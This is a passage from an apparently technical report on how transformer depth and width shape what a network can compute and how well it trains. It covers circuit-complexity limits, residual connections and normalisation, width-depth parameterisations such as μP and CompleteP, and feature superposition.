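The theorems so far concern networks with a fixed number of inputs. A language model must handle short and long texts with the same parameters, so theorists ask how its abilities change as the text grows. They usually compare the transformer with a Boolean circuit, a diagram of simple gates that turn bits into other bits. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), circuits suit this purpose because a transformer works in parallel through a fixed number of layers, unlike a machine that reads one symbol after another.

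The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. Depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and it must stay the same for every input length n. Size is the number of gates, which may grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n². Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or majority (which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1), and can take any number of inputs. These circuits can count, sort and multiply long numbers, but they can't carry out more steps in succession when the input gets longer.

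A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't either. Attention computes its weighted sums at all positions at once. If every number has on the order of log n bits, a few layers of majority gates can compute each sum, even with a million terms. A constant number of circuit layers can therefore simulate one transformer layer, and 96 times as many can simulate 96 transformer layers, whether the text has a hundred tokens or a million. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states the resulting theorem, which William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023, that one forward pass (one run of the network from its input to its scores for the next token) stays within TC⁰.

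Extra width doesn't overcome this limit, because it adds gates in parallel without adding successive steps. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves this for any width that grows as a polynomial in n. If the numbers have fixed precision, as they do on real chips, the transformer is further limited to AC⁰, a class without majority gates, and can't count beyond a certain point.

### Problems that need a little more depth

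Some simple-looking problems appear to lie outside TC⁰. One is to work out where each of five different cups in a row ends up after a long list of rearrangements. The lists that return every cup to its starting place form a regular language, which means that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise them by reading one rearrangement at a time. Another such problem is graph connectivity, for example deciding whether a map of one-way streets has any route from one junction to another.

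*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that depth proportional to the logarithm of n is enough for both. Instead of processing rearrangements from left to right, a network can merge each neighbouring pair into one, then merge neighbouring results, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a list of 1,024. The construction uses four layers per round plus five more, so this list needs 45 layers. By the same formula, a 32-layer transformer can handle any regular language on inputs of up to 54 symbols.

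For the street map, the first round finds every route of at most two streets, the second joins these into routes of at most four, and each later round doubles the maximum length again. The construction uses two layers per round plus 18 more, so 38 layers are enough for 1,024 junctions. But it also needs a blank token for every combination of three junctions, which is about a billion tokens for 1,024 junctions, so the sequence length becomes impractical long before the depth does.

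If these problems lie outside TC⁰, a fixed-depth transformer could solve them only if its width grew faster than any polynomial in n, because polynomial width keeps it inside TC⁰.

### Writing and looping as substitutes

A model can also get more steps by writing. In a chain of thought, it generates intermediate text before its answer, and each new token goes back in at the first layer. How much this adds depends on the length of the chain. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that with about n steps a transformer can follow the cups, in effect by noting the new state after every move. With polynomially many steps it can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. (Both results assume a slightly more flexible form of the usual rescaling step.)

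With only about log n chain-of-thought steps, a transformer stays inside TC⁰, according to a theorem in Merrill and Sabharwal's later paper. A chain that short, in a fixed vocabulary, has only polynomially many possible token sequences, and a circuit can check them all in parallel. So ten extra rounds of layers can compute something that ten extra tokens apparently can't. A round of layers updates a whole vector at every position, while a written token passes on only one choice from the vocabulary.

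Another option is a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers repeatedly and so gains depth without gaining parameters. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) shows that (log n)^k loops give the power of the class TC^k, whose circuits have depth proportional to (log n)^k. However, Merrill and Sabharwal's looped construction for regular languages uses eight layers per round, while separate layers need only four. The loops also have to run one after another.

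*Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) compares depth with written reasoning as ways for a transformer to answer questions with a tree structure, such as whether "(true or false) and not (false and true)" is true. A deep transformer answers all the sub-questions at one level of the tree at the same time, so its depth only has to match the tree's. A shallow transformer can instead write out its reasoning, using about as many tokens as the tree has nodes. For a balanced tree of a thousand nodes, the deep transformer needs roughly ten layers, and the shallow one needs roughly a thousand tokens. The shallow model can be much smaller, but it takes far longer to answer.

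### A test at equal size

Merrill and Sabharwal also checked whether training finds solutions like these. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects, up to 1,024 per sequence, using the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. At each position the model had to give the combined result so far. One series of models had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had six layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. For each shape, they recorded the furthest position n at which the best training run still reached 95 per cent accuracy, and fitted two lines:

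ℓ = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 (at width 512)

n = 7.2 log₂ m − 41.7 (at depth 6)

Adding about five layers doubled the length that a model could handle, while doubling the width added about seven positions. A model with 24 layers of width 512 and one with 6 layers of width 1,024 both have about 75 million parameters by the formula 12m²ℓ, where m is the width and ℓ is the number of layers. The fitted lines put the deep model's limit near position 310 and the wide model's near 30.

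This large effect appeared in trained networks, so training could make use of the extra depth, at least on this task. The agreement with the theory is looser than it looks, though. The theoretical construction would need 41 layers for 310 positions, but the trained models managed with 24, so the construction evidently uses more layers than necessary. The line for width is based on four widths at a single depth. The paper also uses a task that theory had already identified as hard for shallow networks, and it acknowledges that width may matter more for tasks that are easy to parallelize or rely heavily on stored knowledge.

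### The conjectures behind the limits

The constructions hold unconditionally, but the claims about what fixed depth can't do depend on conjectures. The claim about the cups assumes that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. NC¹ is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows as log n and whose gates take two inputs each, and the hardest regular languages are as hard as anything in it. The claim about the one-way streets assumes that TC⁰ ≠ NL, where NL is a larger class whose hardest problems include this connectivity problem. A proof of the first conjecture would also prove the second, because NL contains NC¹.

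Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, but *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) described it in January as a fundamental open problem. AI systems have since solved several famous related problems. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. That result concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers, while this section uses Boolean circuits. None of that autumn's headline results settled whether TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, so the conjecture still appears to be open.

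The wide belief that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ is weaker evidence than it used to be. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from it (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *The Exponential Time Refutation*). If TC⁰ turned out to equal NC¹, polynomial-size circuits of fixed depth could follow the cups through a list of any length, and the theoretical argument for depth over width on that task would fail. The log-depth constructions and the measurements would still hold.

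Some limits, such as Telgarsky's separation, are proved without assuming a conjecture. Another follows from Johan Håstad's 1986 proof that fixed-depth circuits of AND and OR gates need exponentially many gates to compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A transformer with fixed depth and fixed precision therefore can't compute parity for strings of every length.

### Eighty layers or ninety-three

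These results can rule out extreme shapes, such as the transformer with no layers that can't output the name Bob. The induction head, a common copying mechanism, needs two attention layers. Six layers would be a poor choice for a model that has to track 300 rearrangements in a single pass.

The theorems are of little use for comparing Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, with Kimi K3, which has 93. Merrill and Sabharwal's formula guarantees that 80 layers can handle any regular language on inputs of about 220,000 symbols, and 93 layers on about 2.1 million, so both are enough for a text of 128,000 tokens. The formula gives only a sufficient depth, and trained models did better than it guarantees in the experiment. The TC⁰ theorem places the same limit on both models because it treats depth as a constant.

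Yehudai and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Lijie Chen and co-authors that transformers with L layers are strictly weaker than those with L + 1 on a task that chains functions together, so a single extra layer can matter in principle. But Chen's group designed that task to separate the two depths, and nobody has shown that ordinary text contains anything like it at a depth of 80. To prefer 93 layers over 80 on these grounds, a designer would have to know that some next words depend on more than 80 successive steps that the model can't write out, and that training would produce a model that performs them.

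## Why some shapes train well and others fail

Gradient descent can improve an early layer only if a change there still affects the loss after passing through every later layer. If each layer shrinks a signal to 0.9 of its size, about 0.00003 of it is left after 100 layers. If each layer instead enlarges the signal by a factor of 1.1, it ends up nearly 14,000 times as large. The factors multiply, so a small error of scale repeated in every layer becomes a huge one in a deep network.

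Gradients can also shrink or grow too much, because training computes them from the loss back to the first layer, multiplying by a matrix of derivatives at each layer. If the product shrinks towards zero, called a vanishing gradient, the early layers barely change. If it grows very large, one update can ruin the weights.

### Starting the weights at the right size

The first weights are random, and designers can choose how large they are. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, worked out the right size for networks that use ReLU. Take a neuron that adds up m inputs x, each multiplied by an independent random weight w with an average of zero. The variance of the sum y is

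Var(y) = m · Var(w) · E(x²)

where E(x²) is the average square of an input. Each input has just come through a ReLU, which wiped out the negative half of the values, so E(x²) is half the variance of the sums in the layer below. One layer therefore multiplies the variance by ½ · m · Var(w). That factor is exactly one when

Var(w) = 2/m

At a width of 512, the weights should start with a standard deviation of 0.0625. The same calculation for gradients gives the same rule if all layers are equally wide.

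An older rule, from Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, did not account for the ReLU and set the variance to 1/m. With ReLUs, signals then shrink by a factor of √2 per layer, or about 2,000 over 22 layers and 33,000 over 30. Kaiming He and colleagues could train a 22-layer image network with either this rule or their own, but a 30-layer one stalled completely under the older rule and trained under theirs. Other designers had used a standard deviation of 0.01 at every width. In one network with ten convolutional layers (which apply the same small filter across an image), this made the gradient at the second layer about 17,000 times too small.

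So weights that suit one width are the wrong size for another. The rule holds only on average, and only at the start, because training soon makes the weights depend on each other. Batch normalisation, also from 2015, helps by rescaling each layer's values throughout training.

### A 56-layer network that did worse than a 20-layer one

These two techniques let designers train networks with tens of layers, but beyond a certain depth the results got worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) gave the best-known demonstration in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They trained plain networks, in which each layer's output replaces its input, on 50,000 small images. The 56-layer network had a higher error than the 20-layer one even on the training images, so overfitting couldn't be the reason. On a set of 1.28 million images, a 34-layer plain network misclassified 28.54 per cent of the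 validation images and an 18-layer one 27.94 per cent, and the deeper network again had the higher training error.

The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its 20 layers and using the other 36 to pass their input along unchanged. Training did not find weights that good, which makes this an unusually clear case of what Kutyniok calls optimisation error.

Vanishing gradients probably did not cause the problem. The networks used batch normalisation, and He and colleagues checked that the gradients had healthy sizes. Training three times as long didn't help. He and colleagues suspected that very deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, but did not explain why.

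Their remedy was the residual connection, which makes a group of layers add to its input instead of replacing it:

x′ = x + F(x)

If some layers should leave their input unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero, which is much easier than teaching several nonlinear layers to copy their input. The connection has no parameters, so the comparison with plain networks is fair. With it, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03 per cent, while the 18-layer network's barely changed, at 27.88 per cent. On the small images, a 110-layer residual network had an error of 6.43 per cent, while a plain network of the same depth stayed above 60 per cent.

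He and colleagues also trained a residual network with 1,202 layers. It fitted the training images almost perfectly but misclassified 7.93 per cent of the test images, more than the 110-layer network did. They attributed the higher test error to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million parameters and only 50,000 training images.

A few months later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, explained why the addition helps. The final state of a residual network is the state at any earlier layer plus everything added since. The gradient at that earlier layer is therefore

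(gradient at the end) × (1 + slope of everything added since)

The shortcuts in a residual network carry the final gradient back to every layer at full strength, whatever the weights are. If each shortcut halved its input, the gradient carried this way would also be halved at every shortcut. After the 54 shortcuts of a 110-layer network, only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ of it would remain, and such a network failed to train properly.

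Kaiming He and colleagues also replaced the plain shortcuts with trainable ones. These could have learned to copy their input exactly, so the new network could compute everything the old one could and more. But its test error was 12.22 per cent, nearly double the old network's 6.61, and its training error was also higher, so the added expressivity had made the network harder to train.

### Where to put the normalisation

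Transformers combine residual connections with layer normalisation, which takes the m numbers at one position, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The original transformer of 2017 normalised the stream after each addition, an arrangement called Post-LN. Most current models use Pre-LN, which normalises only the copy that a branch (the attention or feed-forward part) takes in:

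Post-LN: x′ = Norm(x + F(x))

Pre-LN: x′ = x + F(Norm(x))

Post-LN puts layer normalisation on the direct path, while Pre-LN leaves that path clear. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, showed how this affects gradients before training begins. In Post-LN, the gradients near the output are large however many layers the network has, and they tend to shrink towards the input. In Pre-LN, the squared length of the stream grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, ℓ. A final normalisation divides the stream by its length, which makes the gradients smaller by a factor of about √ℓ and keeps them similar in all layers.

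Post-LN models therefore need a warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from almost zero. Xiong and colleagues trained a Post-LN model to translate German into English and scored it by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. It scored about 34 with a warm-up of 4,000 updates and 8.45 without it. A Pre-LN model reached about 34 with no warm-up.

Researchers disagree about the explanation, though. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) shows that gradients vanish only in the decoder of a Post-LN translation model. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes a rival explanation, the amplification effect, in which a Post-LN model's output depends so heavily on its branches that small weight changes shift it too far.

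Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, argues that the size of the gradient does not fully explain whether a network trains, because a gradient can keep its size and still lose rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which it can vary. Matrix multiplications and nonlinear functions tend to reduce rank, and a residual connection preserves it by giving the gradient a path around them. In Pre-LN, the residual stream grows while each branch's output stays about the same size, so later branches have less influence and the loss of rank levels off. In Post-LN, every normalisation resets the stream's scale, so the branches keep their full influence and the rank collapses.

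Everett tested this on small residual networks that classify images. Where the initial rank had collapsed to 1 or 2 per cent of the width, accuracy fell towards chance, even at the best of several learning rates. Rank collapse might also explain the poor results of the 34-layer plain network, whose gradients had healthy sizes but may have varied in too few directions, though Everett didn't test that network. In Pre-LN networks, the declining influence of successive layers protects the gradient but also leaves the late layers with little effect.

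### Infinitely wide networks

Width affects training too, and theorists usually study its effect by first letting it go to infinity. Their main tool is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. For a network with output f and parameters θ, it is

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θ) · (∂f(x′)/∂θ)

where the sum runs over all the parameters. With squared error, a small step on example x′ changes the output on x by the learning rate times K(x, x′) times the error on x′. If K stayed fixed, the whole course of training would follow from simple linear equations. In a real network K changes as the weights do, at a rate that depends on a second, more complicated kernel. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) shows that the second depends on a third, and so on without end.

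Under a common choice of scaling, K stops changing when the width is infinite. A short calculation shows why. Let the output be a scaled sum over the m neurons of the last hidden layer:

f = (1/√m) · Σ vᵢhᵢ

Here hᵢ is the value of a neuron and vᵢ is a random weight of about size 1. Suppose training has to raise the output f by 1. If every hᵢ moves by about 1/√m in the direction that raises f, each neuron adds about 1/m, and all m neurons together add about 1. At a width of m = 10,000, each neuron moves by only about 0.01, and at infinite width it doesn't move. The output can still fit the training data, but the hidden layers keep the random features they started with.

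Roberts and Yaida's *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* calls the infinite-width limit a poor model of deep networks, which learn new features, unlike networks in this limit. Training would not make a network in this limit any better at detecting, say, that a name had appeared earlier in a sentence.

### Depth divided by width

Roberts and Yaida put the missing behaviour back by calculating corrections in powers of 1/m. They find that the corrections depend on width only in comparison with depth, through the ratio

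r = ℓ/m

which is the aspect ratio turned upside down. A network with 10 layers of width 1,000 and one with 100 layers of width 10,000 should depart from the infinite-width limit by about the same amount.

The rule Var(w) = 2/m keeps the squared length of a signal steady on average, but in any particular random network each layer multiplies it by a factor that varies around one, with a variance of 5/m. These variations build up over ℓ layers, so the logarithm of the squared length has a variance of roughly 5ℓ/m, which is proportional to the ratio of depth to width. If depth is a hundredth of width, the squared length usually ends up within about 25 per cent of its typical value. If depth equals width, it can easily be nine times too large or too small, depending on the random seed.

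Boris Hanin and Mihai Nica proved in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) that, for ReLU networks, the kernel's random spread and its average change in the first training step both grow exponentially with the depth-to-width ratio ℓ/m. If depth and width go to infinity together, the kernel remains random and keeps changing, so even an infinitely large network can learn features.

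According to Roberts and Yaida, when r is practically zero, the neurons don't interact and the network learns no features. When r is small but not zero, the network learns features, and the first correction describes it well. When r is much larger than one, the network is chaotic and behaves differently with every random start. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) found in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* that the first correction matched randomly sampled networks from a width of about 20, so it can be accurate even in narrow networks.

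The theory implies that a deeper network should usually be wider as well, but it doesn't give a recommended ratio for transformers. GPT-3 has r = 0.008 and Kimi K3 has 0.013, so both belong to the middle case, as does every model in this report's table of released models. Roberts and Yaida argue that an optimal ratio exists but that residual connections raise it, so a figure for plain networks wouldn't apply to networks that have them. The theory is compatible with the small values of r in released models, but also with many shapes that nobody has released.

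### From a narrow model to a wide one

The best learning rate also depends on width. Most language models are trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, regardless of the gradient's size. A neuron with m inputs has m weights, and their changes mostly push its value in the same direction, so the value moves by about mη. Doubling the width therefore doubles how far the value moves at the same learning rate.

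Greg Yang, Edward Hu and their colleagues developed the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, so that features change by about the same amount per training step at every width. For the matrices inside the layers, μP makes both the learning rate and the initial variance inversely proportional to the width. It leaves the embedding's learning rate unchanged and multiplies the final scores by a factor that also shrinks as the width grows. If 0.01 is the best learning rate at a width of 256, a model of width 4,096 should use 0.000625 for its inner matrices. A developer can then tune a small model and reuse the settings, scaled in this way, for a larger one.

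Under μP, features keep changing during training even in the infinite-width limit. The frozen features of the kernel limit therefore result from how that limit scales the network, not from width alone.

### From a shallow model to a deep one

μP doesn't correct for depth. As layers add more and more to the residual stream, the best learning rate drifts again. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared ways of preventing this by shrinking what each branch adds:

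x′ = x + F(x)/ℓ^α

CompleteP is the version with α = 1. In practice, all scaling was relative to a two-layer base model, so a branch in a 100-layer model has a multiplier of 2/100.

A multiplier of 1/√ℓ (α = ½) is enough to keep the stream stable at the start. The branches then add random vectors, which partly cancel, so that ℓ of them add up to only √ℓ times the size of one. The case for 1/ℓ comes from what happens during training. Suppose a branch multiplies its input by two matrices, A and then B. Training changes them by ΔA and ΔB, and the product changes by

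B·ΔA + ΔB·A + ΔB·ΔA

The first two terms make up the linear approximation, and the third is the joint effect of changing both matrices. The weight changes have to scale as ℓ^(α−1) to keep the total change in the stream steady as depth grows. With α = ½, the third term is only about a tenth as large as the others at 100 layers, and it keeps shrinking with depth. Each branch therefore behaves more and more like its own linear approximation, which is a milder form of the freezing in very wide networks. With α = 1, all three terms keep their proportions and the learning rate needs no adjustment for depth. CompleteP also has rules for weight decay and for a small constant in Adam.

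Dey and colleagues varied the depth from 2 to 128 layers. The best learning rate and initial weight size stayed the same across depths only under CompleteP. They then trained models with 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion parameters (not counting embeddings) in many shapes, using 20 tokens per parameter. The table gives the validation loss for two shapes at the largest size.

| Shape at 1.5 billion parameters | Aspect ratio (m/ℓ) | μP | 1/√ℓ | CompleteP |
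|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 62 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 4.6 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |

CompleteP needed 11.8 per cent less computation than μP to reach the same loss with the 32-layer shape, and 34.4 per cent less with the 179-layer one. The 179-layer model still had a higher loss than the 32-layer model, but the gap was 0.044 nats with CompleteP, compared with 0.084 with μP. So about half of the deeper model's apparent disadvantage came from the training settings.

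The best aspect ratio was the same under μP and CompleteP, and it rose with model size, to about 60 at 1.5 billion parameters. CompleteP mainly narrowed the gap in loss between that ratio and others. Under CompleteP, a model with an aspect ratio of 11.8 came within 1 per cent of the best loss, while under μP the ratio had to be at least 38.7. This gives developers more freedom to fit a model to their hardware. For example, a chip with little memory can load a narrow model one layer at a time, although a deep model takes longer to produce output.

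The evidence covers only three model sizes, and the largest is far smaller than any released model in the table. But the advantage over μP persisted when Dey and colleagues trained the two smaller sizes on ten times as much text.

### Why theorists gave different rules for depth

Other theorists had recommended 1/√ℓ, and one group led by Yang had argued that learning rates couldn't transfer across depth under any such rule. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to the number of transformations in each branch. A branch with only one matrix has no joint term like ΔB·ΔA, so any multiplier up to about 1/√ℓ satisfies the paper's conditions. With two or more matrices, the joint term appears, and keeping it in proportion requires a multiplier of 1/ℓ.

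Both parts of a transformer layer apply several matrices in a row, so this analysis favours CompleteP for transformers. Zheng and colleagues derived the conditions for a linear network after a single update, and gave assumptions under which the conditions extend to realistic training. In their tests on language models similar to GPT-2, learning rates transferred reliably under the 1/ℓ rule but often failed to transfer under the rule for single-matrix branches.

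Few large models seem to follow either rule. Everett lists models from Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, among others, that leave their branches at full strength, and suggests that stronger branches may help on practical tasks. Everett also found that 1/√ℓ is the multiplier that keeps the gradient's initial rank the same at every depth. The ideal rule for the first step can therefore differ from the one that best preserves learning later.

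### Networks with a thousand layers

Networks that control simulated robots usually have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained networks with up to 1,024. They used a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. They gave the program a goal but no demonstrations of how to reach it. One part, the critic, learned to predict whether an action in a given situation would lead to the goal. It learned this by telling apart states from the same attempt and states from different attempts. Another part, the actor, learned to choose the actions that the critic rated highest.

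Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance by a factor of 2 to 5 on robot-arm tasks, more than 20 in long mazes, and more than 50 on some humanoid tasks. Performance often improved in jumps. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over a wall that blocked its way in a maze.

Increasing depth also helped more than increasing width. In all three environments where Wang and colleagues compared them, a network with 8 layers of width 256 beat one with 4 layers of width 2,048, even though the wider network had many times more parameters.

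Those deep networks had residual connections and layer normalisation, and probably would not have trained without them. If the deepest one kept the width of 256, its depth-to-width ratio r was 4, which would be well into the chaotic range for a plain network. Its 1,024 layers are less extreme than they sound, because each residual branch contained four of them. The network therefore made 256 additions to its residual stream, compared with 192 in GPT-3. Only the critic had 1,024 layers. The team kept the actor at 512 because its loss exploded at 1,024.

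The gains also depended on the learning method. Several standard reinforcement learning methods did no better with more than 4 layers, or did worse. Part of the benefit came from the data, since a better network explores more and so collects better experience. To separate this effect from depth's effect on learning itself, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on experience that a third network had gathered. The deep learner did clearly better when the third network was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. On fixed datasets, 4 layers were often best. Language models also learn from fixed data, at least at first, so the gains from depth in reinforcement learning are weak evidence that language models would benefit from a thousand layers.

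### When the learning rate is at fault

A shape can look bad because it was trained at the wrong learning rate. In Xiong and colleagues' translation experiments, the same Post-LN model, with a short warm-up of 500 updates, scored 31.16 at a peak learning rate of 0.0005 and 2.77 at 0.001.

This mistake affects deep networks more, because the highest stable learning rate falls with depth, as Everett found in the image experiments. If an experimenter tunes the learning rate on a shallow model and uses it for every shape, the comparison favours shapes close to that model's. Dey and colleagues argue that this happened in earlier studies of the best aspect ratio.

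One solution is to tune the learning rate separately for each shape, which takes many more training runs. Another is to use a parameterisation that keeps the best learning rate the same across shapes, and to check that it does so on a few small models. This check matters most for short trial runs, because Dey and colleagues found that models trained on more text per parameter were less sensitive to the learning rate. Sometimes tuning shows that the shape itself is at fault, as with Everett's collapsed networks, which stayed near chance at every learning rate in the sweep.

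## How width limits the features a network can hold

A transformer of width m passes only m numbers from one layer to the next at each position. Those numbers have to encode everything that later layers will use from that position, such as which token it is, whether the text is in French, and which names have come up. Researchers call such properties features. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, but surely more than 12,288 features help to predict the next word.

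### Features as directions

Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of these m numbers. If feature i is present with strength fᵢ, and its direction is a vector wᵢ of length 1, the state at that position is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

One well-known sign of this is that the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", comes out close to "queen". A neuron in the next layer can look for feature i by using wᵢ as its weights. It then computes the dot product of wᵢ and h, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products:

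wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. That sum is interference. It vanishes if all the directions are at right angles, but m dimensions have room for only m such directions. Storing more features than that, and accepting some interference, is called superposition.

Superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Two features each take the value 1 with probability p and are otherwise 0, and a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores both. A decoder interprets a positive h as feature 1 and a negative h as feature 2. This fails only when both features are active and cancel out, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing feature 1 perfectly and ignoring feature 2 gives an expected squared error of p. If each feature is active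 5 per cent of the time, the error is 0.005 when the features share the number and 0.05 when feature 2 is ignored. The decoder has to be nonlinear, because the best linear one recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

### The toy models of 2022

Several researchers had already suggested that networks do this. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed it happening in networks small enough to inspect completely. Their networks squeezed a list x of n artificial features into m numbers and then tried to restore it:

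x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

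Elhage and colleagues explain this by weighing the benefit of representing one more feature against the interference it causes. Without the ReLU, the harm from interference is always at least as large as the benefit of the extra feature, so a linear network never gains by storing more than m features. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a slightly negative bias b removes small positive interference too. The researchers warned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. The networks described here only had to copy random numbers, although others in the paper learned to compute absolute values. The researchers also knew the features in advance because they had made them up.

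### How much two directions overlap

Real networks have thousands of dimensions, where there is much more room for directions that are almost at right angles. Take two random vectors of length 1 and choose the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. Their dot product is then the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's m entries add up to 1, so each square is 1/m on average, and the overlap is typically about

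1/√m

At a width of 4,096 that is 1/64, or 0.0156. The squared overlap, which matters for squared error, is 1/4,096.

When there are many more features than dimensions, choosing their directions carefully reduces overlap only slightly compared with choosing them at random. The average squared overlap of n directions in m dimensions can't be lower than (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). For 50,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is therefore at least 0.0150.

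Interference adds up when several features are active. If 100 other features are active at full strength, their contributions mostly have random signs, so the total is about √100 × 1/64 = 0.16, and the network can still distinguish a present feature from an absent one. In the worst case, all 100 contributions have the same sign and add up to 1.56, which is more than the signal. For one linear readout to be reliable for every combination of k active features, the width must therefore grow nearly as k². Shi and colleagues report a recent proof that no choice of directions avoids this. The total number of possible features matters much less, because the required width grows only with its logarithm.

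Storing features is also easier than computing new ones from them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit on tasks in which a network must compute whether both features in particular pairs are active. A network of width m can store a number of features exponential in m, but one of fixed depth and precision that can perform any task in this family can produce only on the order of m²/log m outputs.

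### From overlap to loss

Liu, Liu and Gore used this geometry in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) to explain why wider language models have lower loss. They trained toy networks like those of 2022, with widths from 8 to 1,024 and 10,240 features, some of which occurred much more often than others. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training rule that normally shrinks the weights. Ordinary decay left most features without a direction (weak superposition), while reversed decay pushed every feature's vector towards length 1 (strong superposition).

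Suppose that, under strong superposition, only feature j is active, with strength v. Output i should be zero but receives v(wᵢ · wⱼ), which gives a squared error of about v²/m. The number of features stays the same as the network widens, so the total error is proportional to 1/m. The ReLU and the bias remove some of the interference, but Liu and colleagues argue that neither changes the exponent. They measured exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three quite different patterns of feature frequency.

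A language model has a different loss, so the argument needs another step. The unembedding matrix has one row for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the final state. Suppose the final state points exactly along the correct token's row, which has length s. Every other token j should score zero, but it scores a small overlap oⱼ. The loss is then

−ln p = ln(1 + Σ exp(oⱼ − s))

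For small overlaps, exp(oⱼ) is about 1 + oⱼ + oⱼ²/2. Liu and colleagues argue that the first two terms make contributions to the loss that barely depend on width. The squared term shrinks as 1/m, and so does its contribution. Doubling the width should halve that contribution, but it also quadruples the number of parameters per layer.

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between rows of the unembedding fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the width. This is weak evidence by itself, because random rows would give the same result. The losses are more informative. After allowing for a constant that no model can remove, Liu and colleagues found that loss fell as 1/m^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred α = 0.88 ± 0.06 from published fits to Chinchilla, a set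 of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling.

Both figures are close to 1, but they don't isolate the effect of width, because wider models in these families are usually deeper as well. Liu and Gore later fitted separate terms for width and depth. They fixed the width exponent at 1, so a good fit shows that the law is compatible with the data but doesn't rule out other exponents. They found the Pythia losses consistent with the law, but less conclusive about width than about training time, because that family covers a narrow range of sizes. The Chinchilla models support the law better, with more data points and a wider range of widths.

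The law fails in the toy networks when superposition is weak. It also fails when a few features are far more common than the rest. Only about m²/2 directions can stay nearly at right angles to one another, and the remaining features have to crowd together. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, Liu and colleagues found that the exponent of the loss is about

max{1, 2(α − 1)}

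Loss therefore falls faster than 1/m when α is above 1.5. They observed this rule and explained its two extremes, but did not derive where the transition between them occurs. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, well inside the range where the 1/m law holds.

The test on language models treats each token as one feature and examines only the unembedding. Shi and colleagues point out that it does not measure the intermediate layers, where features such as "a name that came up earlier" would have to be.

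### The case for data as the cause

Most earlier theories trace the exponent to the data. In these theories, a model learns the most common features or skills first, and its loss comes from the ones it hasn't learned. Liu and colleagues found this pattern under weak superposition, where the exponent was about α − 1. With α = 1.2, doubling the width would lower the loss by 13 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under the 1/m law.

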